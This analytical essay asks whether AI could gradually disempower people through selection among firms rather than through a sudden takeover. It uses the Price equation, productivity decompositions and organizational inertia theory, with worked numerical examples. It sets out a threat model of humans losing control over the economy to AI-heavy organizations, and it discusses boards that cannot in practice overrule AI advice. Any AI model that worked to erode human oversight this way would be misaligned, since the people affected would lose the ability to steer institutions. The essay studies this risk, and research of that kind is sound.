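# Selection among AI-augmented organizations as a driver of gradual disempowerment

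## The argument and its premises

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI mostly dealt with people misusing a powerful system, or with a system deceiving its makers and seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described a slower route, in which people as a whole lose influence even though each AI system may do what its users ask. A conference version, *Position* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

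Firms decide whom to hire, what to make and where to invest, so much of any gradual disempowerment would happen through them. A population of firms can change because its members change, or because some firms start and grow while others shrink and close. Sociologists have argued for about half a century over how much each matters. AI adds a reason to care about the answer, because if firms that leave less for people to do keep growing and the others keep closing, people could lose influence over the economy without anyone deciding that they should.

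### Why economies and states serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why markets and governments serve people fairly well, which is usually taken for granted. They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they trace it to two sources. Explicit alignment comes from people's deliberate efforts to steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for human labour and thought. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and more or less willing, whatever its rulers feel about them. They think implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

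A person in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain running. The buyer has money mainly from doing work that somebody else wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has barely changed in more than a century. The economy therefore largely serves the people whose work it needs. If AI systems do that work instead, households lose their wages. Unless governments redistribute money on an unprecedented scale, households then have less to spend, and producers have less reason to care what households want.

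AI would also weaken explicit alignment, partly by weakening implicit alignment. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and a police officer's refusal to fire on a crowd matters because the government needs police officers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue as a partial preview, because governments that don't need their citizens' taxes tend to become more independent of those citizens.

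They argue that the damage then spreads. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the harsher one, they cannot afford land, energy or other necessities, which could plausibly lead to human extinction. People disagree about how seriously to take these arguments. 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, rates the problem as potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but is very uncertain about how likely any version of it is.

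### What happens to those who resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers at all levels will soon come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and they add, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The argument depends on this second claim. A company that prefers human managers can keep them, but if the claim is true, this does little to preserve human influence because the company will eventually be displaced. Otherwise, human influence can last wherever somebody wants it enough to accept the disadvantages of keeping it.

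The claim is about which organizations remain after competition has run for a while. Kulveit and colleagues state it but do not measure it. Later in the paper they give a version for companies, in which strict human oversight puts a firm at a serious disadvantage. They also propose metrics, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how far human influence had fallen, but not whether the firms that resisted were the ones that closed. Their proposal to compare how wealth is spread between AI-heavy and human-centred industries comes closer to testing the claim, but it compares industries rather than the firms inside them.

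The word "displaced" also covers two different events. A board can replace a cautious chief executive with an eager one, so that the firm survives but changes its behavior. Or the cautious firm can lose its customers to a rival and close. 80,000 Hours mostly describes firms imitating each other, which doesn't require any of them to close. In its example, a financial firm's AI trading system beats human traders, the firm prospers, and its competitors adopt AI too.

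*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, states the competitive step more cautiously. It considers competition from people working with AI, which is likely to come before competition from AI systems working alone. If such teams express human values less well than people working alone, but still outcompete them by being faster or more capable, then economically important work may drift away from what people value. It is an open question whether either condition holds.

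### Adaptation and selection

Adaptation is change in a population that occurs when existing organizations alter themselves, for example by imitating a rival. Selection is change that occurs when organizations with different traits are founded, grow and die at different rates, for example when some lose to rivals.

A hypothetical street has ten shops, and each owner decides what to stock. Ten years later, software decides this in eight of them. This could have happened through adaptation, if eight owners bought the software and retrained their staff to work with it. It could also have happened through selection, if eight owners changed nothing, lost customers and closed, and eight new shops opened that used the software from their first day. Someone who saw the street only at the start and at the end could not tell which had happened, because the share of shops where software decides what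 to stock rises from zero to 80% in both cases.

Adaptation and selection differ in who agreed to the change. Under adaptation, eight shopkeepers handed over a decision that any of them could have kept, whereas under selection none of the eight handed one over. The founders still chose how to set up their own shops, and the customers chose where to buy their bread, but none of them chose how the street as a whole changed.

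Organizational ecology studies how populations of organizations change through founding, growth, competition and death. Hannan and Freeman proposed it in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) as an alternative to the then-dominant view that organizations adapt. They argued that organizations face strong inertia, or pressure to stay as they are, so models of competition and selection may describe them better. Singh and Lumsden, in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), state the classical position that populations of organizations change largely through births and deaths. Ecologists expect the most resistance to change in an organization's core features: its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. Moving decisions from people to AI systems affects at least authority and technology, so under the classical theory, existing organizations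 should find it hard.

Not everyone accepts the theory. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, listed adaptation versus selection as one of six debates in the field. Geroski (2000), in *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics*, observed that most economists, unlike organizational ecologists, assume organizations can change fairly easily.

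The answer can also depend on what one counts as the organization. Usher and Evans (1996), in *Life and death along gasoline alley*, studied petrol stations together with the companies that own them. They found that selection among stations may lead the parent company to adapt by deliberately replicating the kinds of station that succeed. Anyone making a claim about selection therefore needs to specify the level, such as the station or the parent company. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the idea of levels to AI-augmented organizations, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work or take part in decisions. The paper gives an equation that separates selection between groups from selection among the people and AI systems inside them.

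### The four premises

With these terms, the sentence about resisters expands into an argument:

1. Established organizations cannot change fast enough, so the move to AI comes through founding, growth and failure.
2. This selection is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to shape what organizations are like.
3. It favours organizations in which people decide less.
4. People cannot redirect it by refusing, bargaining or legislating.

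The conclusion is that people lose influence over the economy although nobody chose it.

The word "people" is ambiguous in this argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the 2025 paper, argues that the owners of capital would still receive income even if wages vanished. On that reasoning, as long as AI systems are not badly misaligned, a few owners, executives and officials would probably hold a great deal of power. Most people would have lost influence, but humans would still be in charge.

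**Premise 1** requires only that firms change more slowly than the world around them, not that they be rigid. It would fail if records that follow firms over time showed that most of the move to AI, and most of the shift in who makes decisions, took place inside existing firms. An old insurer that added a customer-service chatbot would be a weak counterexample, since its core features could stay the same. Stronger counterexamples would be old firms that rebuilt their lines of authority or core technology about as thoroughly as a new firm designs them from scratch. People might lose influence that way too, but boards and managers would have chosen it, one firm at a time, and others could identify them and argue with them.

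**Premise 2** is a separate claim because selection can be real but weak. Firms also fail for other reasons, such as a founder falling ill or a loan coming due at a bad moment. The premise would be in doubt if AI use accounted for little of the difference between firms that grow and firms that shrink. It would also be in doubt if the advantage kept reversing, so that heavy automation helped firms one year and sank them the next, or if later firms did not adopt the ways of working that had made earlier ones succeed. In either of those cases, the effects of selection would not accumulate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related objection that one has to look concretely at how strong the pressure to "compete viciously" is, and weigh it against the self-interested reasons that people at the top have for not losing control.

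**Premise 3** is about human control, meaning the share of an organization's consequential decisions that people make, or could reverse in practice. An organization can use a lot of AI and still keep this control. For example, a law firm might have AI systems draft every contract while a lawyer with the time and authority to reject them reads each one. The natural test would compare firms in the same market with similar AI. If those that leave more decisions to people grow and survive at least as well as the rest, the premise is wrong for that market. The premise would also be weaker if customers, lenders or insurers pay extra to have a person accountable for the result.

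The words "in practice" matter in that definition because the formal power to overrule AI systems may be of little use. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to go against its AI systems' advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI systems had the better strategy. If boards regularly overruled AI advice and their firms did fine, that would be evidence against this concern. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and questions whether handing over decisions is a loss at all, since a well-aligned AI system might increase people's effective control over their situation.

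**Premise 4** is that people cannot steer organizational change, meaning they cannot deliberately alter its direction. A good counterexample would be an owner, a union or a government that changed which firms survived, and whose effect lasted after competitors had time to respond. A rule that firms quietly evade, or that only moves the business abroad, would not qualify.

Kulveit and colleagues hold only a qualified version of premise 4. They expect direct limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because more costly limits give firms more reason to get round them, and because countries that give up the economic gains may fall behind countries that do not. But they also believe that intervention is possible now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful, at least if AI systems are aligned and truthful. It argues that governments can regulate companies, that only a few companies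 and states lead in AI, and that a handful of leaders who repeatedly face the same choice have a fair chance of cooperating.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in such scenarios only makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička would expect conflict and organized resistance to alter the path, as people interpret what is happening and act on it. If that is right, strikes, political movements and new laws should become more common as displacement increases, and should slow it down. This resistance would refute premise 4 only if it changed which organizations survive.

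## Adaptation and selection, and how to measure each

Premise 1 is true only if founding, growth and failure account for most of the move to AI, so testing it requires a way to divide an observed change between selection and adaptation. Evolutionary biologists have had one since 1970, when George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. *Population Thinking, Price’s Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* recommends the method to economists and calls the second part the "innovation effect". Economists who study productivity have their own methods, which divide the change slightly differently.

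### What counts as selection

*The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) builds on Price's work. It defines selection as a change in the make-up of a population whose members keep their properties. In adaptation, the members change and the make-up stays the same. Both could happen on the street of ten shops in the same decade, with some owners buying the software and others closing. Working out how much each contributed would then take some arithmetic.

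Neither "adaptation" nor "selection" implies improvement. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that selection would occur even if a dictator closed the most efficient firms. A bank that automates its lending and loses money has still adapted in the sense used here, although management writers often reserve the word "adaptation" for changes that make a firm better suited to its environment.

Selection also requires traits that persist for some time. If a bank switched its lending decisions between staff and software every week, borrowers and investors would have no stable practice to favour or punish.

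Finally, to call a change selection is to make a claim about its cause. A wolverine that kills the slowest reindeer and an avalanche that happens to bury them leave the same herd behind, but the next avalanche is no more likely to bury slow reindeer than fast ones. Biologists call unequal survival "sorting", whatever its cause, and Hodgson and Knudsen want to know the cause before calling it selection. Similarly, if most firms with little human control happen to sell into a booming region, they will grow faster than the rest, even if their lack of human control has nothing to do with it.

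### The Price equation

The equation is:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

For the question of human control, the symbols mean the following:

- z is a firm's human control, from 0 (people make or could reverse none of its consequential decisions) to 1 (people make or could reverse all of them).
- w is the firm's fitness, which here is the number that multiplies its output over the period. A firm with w = 1.4 grew by 40%, and a firm that closed has w = 0.
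- A bar marks an average over all firms, in which each firm counts in proportion to its output at the start. So z̄ is average human control, and w̄ is the growth of the whole industry.
- Δ marks a change over the period, so Δz is the change in one firm's control and Δz̄ the change in the average.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and control: the average of w times z, minus the product of their two averages. It is positive if firms with more human control grow faster, and negative if they grow more slowly.
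- E(wΔz) is the average of the firms' own changes in control, each multiplied by the firm's growth, because a firm that has grown counts for more in the later average.

The covariance is the selection term, and E(wΔz) is the adaptation term. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in a few lines, using an intermediate average that combines the firms' new shares of output with their old levels of control. The change from the old average to the intermediate one comes only from changes in share, so it is selection. The change from the intermediate average to the new one comes only from changes inside firms, so it is adaptation. Multiplying both changes by w̄ gives the two terms on the right.

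In a hypothetical group of 100 equal-sized firms, people keep most of the control in 80 (z = 0.9) and little in the other 20 (z = 0.3). Over some period, the high-control firms shrink by 10% and hand over some decisions to AI, while the low-control firms grow by 40% but don't otherwise change.

| | 80 high-control firms | 20 low-control firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output before | 80% | 20% | 100% |
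| Human control before | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Output multiplied by | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Share of output after | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Human control after | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.66 |

Average control falls from 0.78 to 0.66, a change of −0.12. The in-between average, which uses the new output shares and the old levels of control, is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.732, so selection contributes 0.732 − 0.78 = −0.048. Adaptation contributes the remaining −0.072, which is the high-control firms' new share of output (0.72) times their change in control (−0.1). No rescaling is needed because w̄ is 1 here. Selection accounts for 40% of the change and adaptation for 60%.

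That 40% depends on several choices. One is whether to weight firms by output or count each firm equally. No firm opened or closed in the example, so counting firms equally would show average control falling from 0.78 to 0.70, with the whole fall due to adaptation. Output seems the better weight for measuring influence over the economy, because a large firm's decisions affect more people. But a study of founding and failure may well count firms, and its selection share would then not be comparable with one based on output.

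Another choice concerns the overlap between the two processes. The high-control firms gave up control and also shrank, which means that their loss of control did a little less damage to the average than it would have done at their old size. The difference is 0.008. In the standard equation this offset belongs to adaptation. Frank also gives an alternative version in which it belongs to selection:

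w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + w̄E(Δz)

Here z′ is a firm's control at the end of the period. In this version, selection contributes −0.04 and adaptation −0.08, so selection's share drops from 40% to a third. Some philosophers of biology prefer this version because it puts all the effects of fitness in one term. Frank finds both versions useful and sees no reason to give up either. The gap of seven percentage points matters little in a made-up example, but it would be a problem if the dispute were about whether selection's share is above or below half.

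Then there is the problem of cause. As Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, notes, the covariance term technically includes luck as well as selection. It also includes the effects of any other trait that goes along with z. If low-control firms are mostly young, and young firms grow faster for reasons of their own, the covariance between control and growth will be negative all the same. Frank's remedy is to model growth as depending on both traits, w = β₁z + β₂y + ε, where y is age, β₁ and β₂ are the effects of each trait with the other held constant, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The selection term then becomes:

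Cov(w, z) = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(y, z)

Var(z) measures how much firms differ in control. The β₁ part is the link between control and growth among firms of the same age, and the β₂ part arises because control is correlated with age, which is itself linked to growth. A regression can separate the two only if the data include some old firms with low control or some young firms with high control. It could not do so if all 20 low-control firms were young and all 80 others were old.

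Critics of the equation have called it a tautology that explains nothing. Frank, who used the word first, accepts it but thinks that much of mathematics is for restating things in a more useful form. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* makes the more practical criticism that people who use the equation borrow statistical terms such as "regression coefficient" without asking, as statisticians do, whether the model is right. Both points matter when the equation is applied to records of firms, where w is the growth the firms actually had. The equation can divide up a past fall in human control, but a selection term of −0.048 this year does not imply another −0.048 next year.

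### Firms with no parent

The Price equation assumes that everything in the later population comes from something in the earlier one. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, stresses that one has to sort the later population by origin, not by present type. A firm that started at 0.9 and ended at 0.3 still belongs in the row for 0.9, and moving it would wrongly count its change as growth of the low-control group. The equation can handle firms that close, which have w = 0, but it has no row for a start-up that didn't come from any firm in the earlier population.

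Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, extended the equation to cover such cases, and Frank gives a simplified version. Let p be the share of the later population that has no ancestor, and z̄* the average control in that part. Then:

Δz̄ = (1 − p)[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)]/w̄ + p(z̄* − z̄)

The last term compares the new firms with the old average. Suppose start-ups with human control of 0.2 join the 100 firms above and produce a tenth of all output at the end of the period. The average now falls by 0.166 to 0.614. Selection among the old firms contributes −0.043 (about 26%), adaptation −0.065 (about 39%), and entry −0.058 (about 35%).

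Whether entry counts as selection is partly a matter of definition. Organizational ecologists count differences in founding rates as selection, and by that definition selection accounts for 61% of the fall. Price's covariance covers only the growth and death of firms that already existed, which gives 26% for the same fall. A figure for selection's share is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how entrants were counted.

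Some new firms do have parents. A spin-off or new subsidiary descends from the firm that set it up, so its output can go in that firm's row. Price's framework also allows partial descent, so an analyst could assign half of a joint venture to each partner. It is less clear how to classify a new firm whose founder spent ten years at an old one and brought its ways of working.

### Weeding out and copying

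Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish two kinds of selection. In subset selection, some members of the population disappear and the rest carry on unchanged. Their standard example is bankruptcy. In generative selection, members that do well in their environment leave more copies, which differ a little from the originals.

In biology, genes get copied and organisms live or die. Hodgson and Knudsen suggest that among firms, routines, meaning established ways of doing things, get copied. The firm deals with customers, lenders and rivals as a single unit, and if it fails, most of its routines probably disappear too. The clearest case of copying is a chain whose head office opens many outlets from one template. Copying can also be much looser. A person can learn to use chopsticks from a film, and a founder could rebuild a competitor's purchasing system from a conference talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia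 of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that evolution by selection does not require exact copies, as long as offspring tend to resemble their parents. Hodgson and Knudsen admit that little is known about how this works among real organizations.

Weeding out and generative selection differ in how far they could reduce human control. Weeding out uses up variation and stops when none is left. Among the original 100 firms, it could lower the average to 0.3 but no further, because no firm started below that. For the average to reach 0.1, somebody would have to create a firm with less human control than any existing one, either by changing an old firm or by founding a new one. Generative selection can continue indefinitely because each round of imperfect copying supplies new variants. Bankruptcies alone therefore cannot explain an outcome in which people have almost no control.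 Weeding out can work fast, though, and Hodgson and Knudsen think it could change a whole distribution of firms within days.

Copying can contribute to both terms of the Price equation. Suppose a hotel chain doubles in size by opening new hotels, and gives the new managers less authority than the old ones have. The chain's growth counts toward the selection term. The difference in authority between old and new hotels counts toward the adaptation term, because it lowers the average control across the enlarged chain.

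### How economists divide productivity growth

Economists have faced nearly the same problem with productivity, which they have much better data on than human control. An industry's productivity is an average over its firms, weighted by each firm's share of output or employment. It can rise in four ways: surviving firms become more productive (the within-firm part), more productive survivors gain share from less productive ones (the between-firm part), productive firms enter, or unproductive firms exit. The within-firm part corresponds to adaptation, and the other three correspond to selection in the ecologists' broad sense.

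Whether an entrant raised or lowered the average depends on the baseline it is compared with. Melitz and Polanec (2015) review the options in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*. Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992), who first reported all four parts for American manufacturing, in effect compared entrants and exiting firms with zero, so in their formula every entrant raises productivity, however unproductive it is, and every exit lowers it. Griliches and Regev (1995) used the industry's average over the beginning and end of the period, and Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) used the average at the beginning. Melitz and Polanec compare entrants with surviving firms at the end of the period, and exiting firms with those same survivors at the beginning.

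They explain the difference with an industry in which turnover has no effect on productivity. Suppose productivity grows by 10% in every firm, while firms that produce a fifth of the output close and identical new firms replace them. Productivity would have grown by 10% without any turnover, so entry and exit should get no credit, and Melitz and Polanec's method gives them none. A method that uses the start of the period as its baseline credits entry with 2 percentage points, because it compares the new firms with firms as they were years earlier. A method that uses the average of the two dates credits entry and exit with 1 point each.

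In real data the differences can be large. Labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing rose by about 50 log points (roughly, percentage points) between 1995 and 2000, and the three methods divide the rise as follows:

| Method | Within firms | Between firms | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griliches and Regev | 30.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | 31.6 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
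| Melitz and Polanec | 32.9 | 12.0 | −2.3 | 7.7 |

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method also has a small "cross" part of about −1.3, for firms whose share and productivity changed together, which is the same kind of overlap as the 0.008 in the worked example. Entry accounts for a fifth of all growth by their method but slightly reduces growth by Melitz and Polanec's, because Slovenian entrants were less productive than the firms already there. The within-firm part stays between 61% and 65% of the total. In this case, the choice of baseline greatly affects how much growth is attributed to each kind of turnover, but has little effect on the split between adaptation and selection. That split might vary more in other data.

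The same arithmetic works with human control in place of productivity. Frank's formula for entrants uses the beginning of the period as the baseline, as Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan do. In the start-up example, average control among the old firms had already fallen to 0.66 by the end of the period. Comparing the start-ups with that figure instead of the original 0.78 shrinks their contribution from −0.058 to −0.046, or from 35% of the change to 28%. When control is falling everywhere, using an early baseline attributes to new firms a decline that the older firms also went through.

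### Hard cases

A hotel manager sees a rival prosper after replacing its booking staff with AI agents, and does the same for fear of going out of business. This is adaptation, because the hotel survives and its own level of human control changes. Competition drove the decision, but the equation sorts changes by where they happen, regardless of cause. If every threatened firm copied its rivals in time, none would fail, the covariance that measures selection could be close to zero, and the entire loss of human control would count as adaptation. A small selection term is therefore weak evidence that competition is mild, since it may instead mean that frightened managers copy their rivals quickly.

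One can also describe this case as selection if the population is booking routines instead of hotels. The automated routine has then gained a copy and the staffed one has lost a copy. This is generative selection in Hodgson and Knudsen's sense, with the manager doing the copying. The two descriptions don't conflict, but premise 1 is about organizations, so the hotel is the right unit for testing it.

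Suppose a low-control competitor buys one of the 80 high-control firms, a family insurer of the same size, then dismisses its managers, replaces its systems and keeps only its name. If nothing else changes, average control in the industry falls by 0.006. An analyst who tracks firms by name will count the whole change as adaptation, since the insurer went from 0.9 to 0.3. An analyst who thinks the insurer ceased to exist will give it w = 0 and its buyer w = 2, and will count the whole change as selection. The equation is exact either way, because Frank's derivation lets the user decide what descends from what.

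A reasonable rule would use the core features that ecologists use: goals, authority, core technology and marketing strategy. If the buyer replaced most of these at once with its own, the insurer can reasonably be said to have died and the buyer to have grown. If the insurer kept most of them, it adapted under a new owner. A careful study would report its results with borderline cases counted both ways.

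Changes of owner can also move firms in and out of a population without any firm opening or closing. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) applied Melitz and Polanec's method to Chinese state-owned plants between 1999 and 2008. Plants counted as entrants if they were new to the data or newly state-owned. Entry accounted for 28% of the rise in the productivity of capital and 26% of the rise in the productivity of labour. The paper treats this as a change in composition that doesn't show whether the existing state plants improved. Defining the population as "AI-augmented firms" would create the same problem each time an existing firm adopted enough AI to enter it.

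Selection can also happen inside a firm. If each of the 80 firms whose human control fell from 0.9 to 0.8 had two equal divisions, with control of 1.0 and 0.8, the fall could have happened because head office closed the first division and gave its work to the second, without either division changing how it worked. This counts as adaptation when comparing firms, where it contributes the same −0.072 as before, but as pure selection when comparing divisions. One can apply Price's equation at each level, splitting each firm's Δz into a selection term and an adaptation term for the units inside it, then doing the same for teams within divisions. In this version of the example, selection explains 40% of the fall in control if one looks at firms and 100% if one looks at divisions. The petrol stations that Usher and Evans studied are a real case of the same thing.

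This case also shows that the level of selection matters for the argument about disempowerment, because selection among a firm's divisions may be one executive's decision, whereas nobody controls selection among firms.

**Adaptation that an AI system decides.** Suppose a retailer's AI system recommends taking over purchasing from the human buyers. The directors have followed its last 200 recommendations, and they approve this one without discussion. The change counts as adaptation because the retailer survives with less human control. The distinction between adaptation and selection matters partly because under adaptation somebody agrees to the change. That becomes less true as z falls, because decisions about how to organize the firm are among the consequential decisions that people may no longer make. At z = 0.9, people probably chose most of the changes in the adaptation term. At z = 0.3,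 the term could be the same size even though people chose very little of it. Detecting this difference would require knowing who proposed each change and whether anybody could have stopped it, because figures on output and control would not show it.

### Deliberate and undeliberate change

Selection can be deliberate, so whether somebody decides on a change does not determine whether it is adaptation or selection. The hard cases are evidence of this, but there are simpler examples. Mann retells an example of Price's in which a shopper picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. The average quality is higher in the basket than in the shop although no apple has changed, so this is selection, and it is deliberate. An investment fund that backs only firms with very few employees selects in the same way, as does a regulator that withdraws licences from lenders where no person reviews refusals.

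Hodgson and Knudsen go further and argue that human choice plays some part in all selection through markets and institutions, even where nobody decided on the overall result, as on the street of shops.

Adaptation can happen without anyone planning it. Claims handlers at an insurer might overrule the software a little less often each month, because it is usually right and they are busy, until after a few years they never overrule it. This is adaptation by any of the definitions above, because human control has fallen inside a surviving firm.

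Measuring how much of the fall in human control comes from adaptation and how much from selection therefore provides evidence about premise 1 but hardly any about premise 4. Even if selection accounted for 90% of the fall, a few dozen investors might be doing most of the selecting, and other people could press them to select differently.

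## Why established organizations change slowly

If premise 1 is right, something must keep established firms from changing in time. The obstacles Hannan and Freeman named in 1977, as summarized in *Organizational Ecology*, include money already spent on assets, managers' limited information, and the existing balance of power inside the firm. A determined manager with a large budget might overcome all of these. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman made a more ambitious argument, structural inertia theory, that the same qualities that help organizations survive also make them resist change.

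### Reliability and resistance

The argument starts from the premise that customers, investors and staff want an organization to be reliable and accountable. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) explain both terms in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* before testing the theory on American airlines. Reliability means delivering what the organization promised, on time and at the promised quality. Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle, and on June 12, 1961 it flew an extra aircraft for a single passenger. The flight lost money, but the news coverage was worth more than the loss. Accountability means being able to document how the organization used its resources and which rules and decisions led to a given result. A hospital, for example, may need to show that a licensed doctor followed accepted procedures, whether or not the patient recovered.

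An organization can do these things only if its structure stays much the same, which it achieves by formalizing its goals and standardizing its routines. But people come to depend on the routines and on their own place in them, so they defend both. The stability that let Eastern promise everyone a seat would also have made it hard to become a different kind of airline.

If customers and investors favour reliable organizations, most survivors will have stable structures, and organizations with stable structures are also the hardest to change. Selection then produces the inertia that the 1977 paper had assumed. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to increase with age, as organizations have more time to standardize, and with size, as they add formal roles and controls.

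They also defined inertia relative to the environment, so an organization has high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. This means a firm's inertia can increase without the firm becoming slower, if its environment starts changing faster. For example, a company that needs five years to rebuild its lines of authority has little inertia if its technology changes once in a generation, but a lot if its technology changes every year.

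The theory applies to an organization's core features, which Hannan and Freeman ranked roughly from hardest to easiest to change: stated goals, authority, technology and marketing strategy. Peripheral features, such as joint ventures or directors shared with other companies, protect the core or connect it to the outside world, and changing them should carry little risk. A university replaces its textbooks all the time, but replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extraordinarily difficult, because the curriculum is central to the university's identity and to how its departments divide resources. A bank can probably replace one forecasting program with another fairly easily, but giving a program the authority to refuse loans is more like changing a core feature.

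### How one change leads to others

Hannan later came to think that the list of four core features was unfounded. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003) pointed out that researchers had classed many different features as core. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003) note in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, for example, that one study counted a new chief executive as a peripheral change, while another counted a new editor-in-chief as a core one.

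Hannan and colleagues proposed that a change is significant if it forces other changes. They model an organization as a set of units, some of which set rules for others. When a unit changes how it works, the units below it may no longer comply with its rules. They adjust, which may require the units below them to adjust too, and so on until every unit complies again. General Motors went through this after it adopted a decentralized structure in 1920. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, recalled that nobody could tell from the original plan which decisions would stay with the divisions. The company then had to make further changes to product policy, coordination and finance.

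The length of such a cascade depends on how the units are connected. Let p be the probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit directly below it. The expected number of forced changes, for each unit that might start the cascade, is then:

c = pR1 + p²R²1 + p³R³1 + …

R is a grid with a 1 wherever the unit in that row sets rules for the unit in that column, and a 0 everywhere else. The **1** at the end of each term is a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up each row. The first term covers units directly below the one that started the change, the second covers units two steps below, and so on. The average of c over all the units is the organization's intricacy, I. Let d be the average time a unit takes to adjust, which the paper calls viscosity. If each unit is equally likely to start a change, the expected total time units spend reorganizing is d × I.

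For three units, with p = 0.5 and d = 3 months, the results are:

| Structure | Forced changes if head office starts | Intricacy | Expected reorganizing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office directs sales and delivery separately | 1 | 0.33 | 1 month |
| Head office directs sales, which directs delivery | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.25 months |
| Head office directs both, and sales also directs delivery | 1.25 | 0.58 | 1.75 months |

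The last column adds up every unit's adjustment time, even if some units adjust at the same time. The third structure has one more line of authority than the second, which makes reorganizing take 40% longer.

The longer a unit spends reorganizing, the more opportunities it misses. This leaves the organization with fewer resources, which makes it more likely to die. The main theorem is therefore that the extra risk of death from a change increases with d × I. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive told the units involved to "keep the plane flying", comparing them to early pilots, who sometimes crashed while trying to fix whatever had set off a warning light.

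This is a derivation, not evidence, and it uses simplifications such as the same p for every pair of units. General Motors also fits it poorly, because the company came to dominate its industry after a reorganization that should have weakened it. Hannan and colleagues suggest that the reorganization did hurt General Motors, but that its main competitors, including Ford, were having similar difficulties. If so, what matters is how much a firm loses compared with its rivals. When a whole industry reorganizes around AI in the same few years, established firms may not lose much ground to each other, but they could lose it to start-ups, which have no old structure to replace.

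*The evolution of inertia* (2004), by the same three authors, considers a population in which change is this risky. It proves that, under its assumptions, the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, meaning one that no new organizations enter. Organizations that reorganize often die at a higher rate, and this weeding out leaves a growing share of survivors that resist reorganizing.

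The effect is stronger when people have less foresight about what a change will set off. Managers who could foresee the whole cascade would only start changes that were worth the trouble. Without that foresight, they will sometimes approve a project they expect to take three months, and it will take three years. Foresight tends to be worse in intricate organizations and in opaque ones, where it is hard to see how the units depend on each other.

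This complicates the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that those who replace people with AI will displace those who resist doing so. Inertia theory implies that established firms that attempt a deep reorganization are in more danger, at least for a while, than those that leave their structure alone. Resisters could still lose to new firms, but the theorem about closed populations does not cover new firms. Premise 1 therefore depends on founders building organizations around AI from the start, as well as on old firms being slow to change.

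### What a change costs and what it gains

A grocery chain that moves purchasing from its staff to software may end up buying food better or worse than before, which researchers call the content effect of the change. The process effect is the disruption during the switch, when the chain may lose experienced buyers, confuse its suppliers and run out of milk, however good the software is. Inertia theory is mainly about process effects, so it can hold even when the new structure is much better than the old one.

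Hannan and Freeman's argument also suggests that a core change raises an organization's risk of failure towards that of a new one. New organizations tend to fail more often than old ones, which sociologists call the liability of newness. Singh and Lumsden explain that people in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles and coordinate with each other, while competing for customers who already have relationships with other organizations. A core change brings some of these problems back, but the risk should fall again as people settle into the new routines.

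Suppose an old firm has a 2% chance of failing each year, and a new structure would eventually halve that risk. In the first three years after the change, the risk is 10%, 6% and then 3%, and from then on it is 1% a year. From the fourth year, the firm is less likely to fail in any given year than if it hadn't changed, but its overall chance of having survived since the change takes about 16 and a half years to catch up with that of an unchanged firm. A study that followed such firms for ten years would find that changing was harmful, even though the content effect was good and permanent. Many of the firms that changed would have closed before they could benefit.

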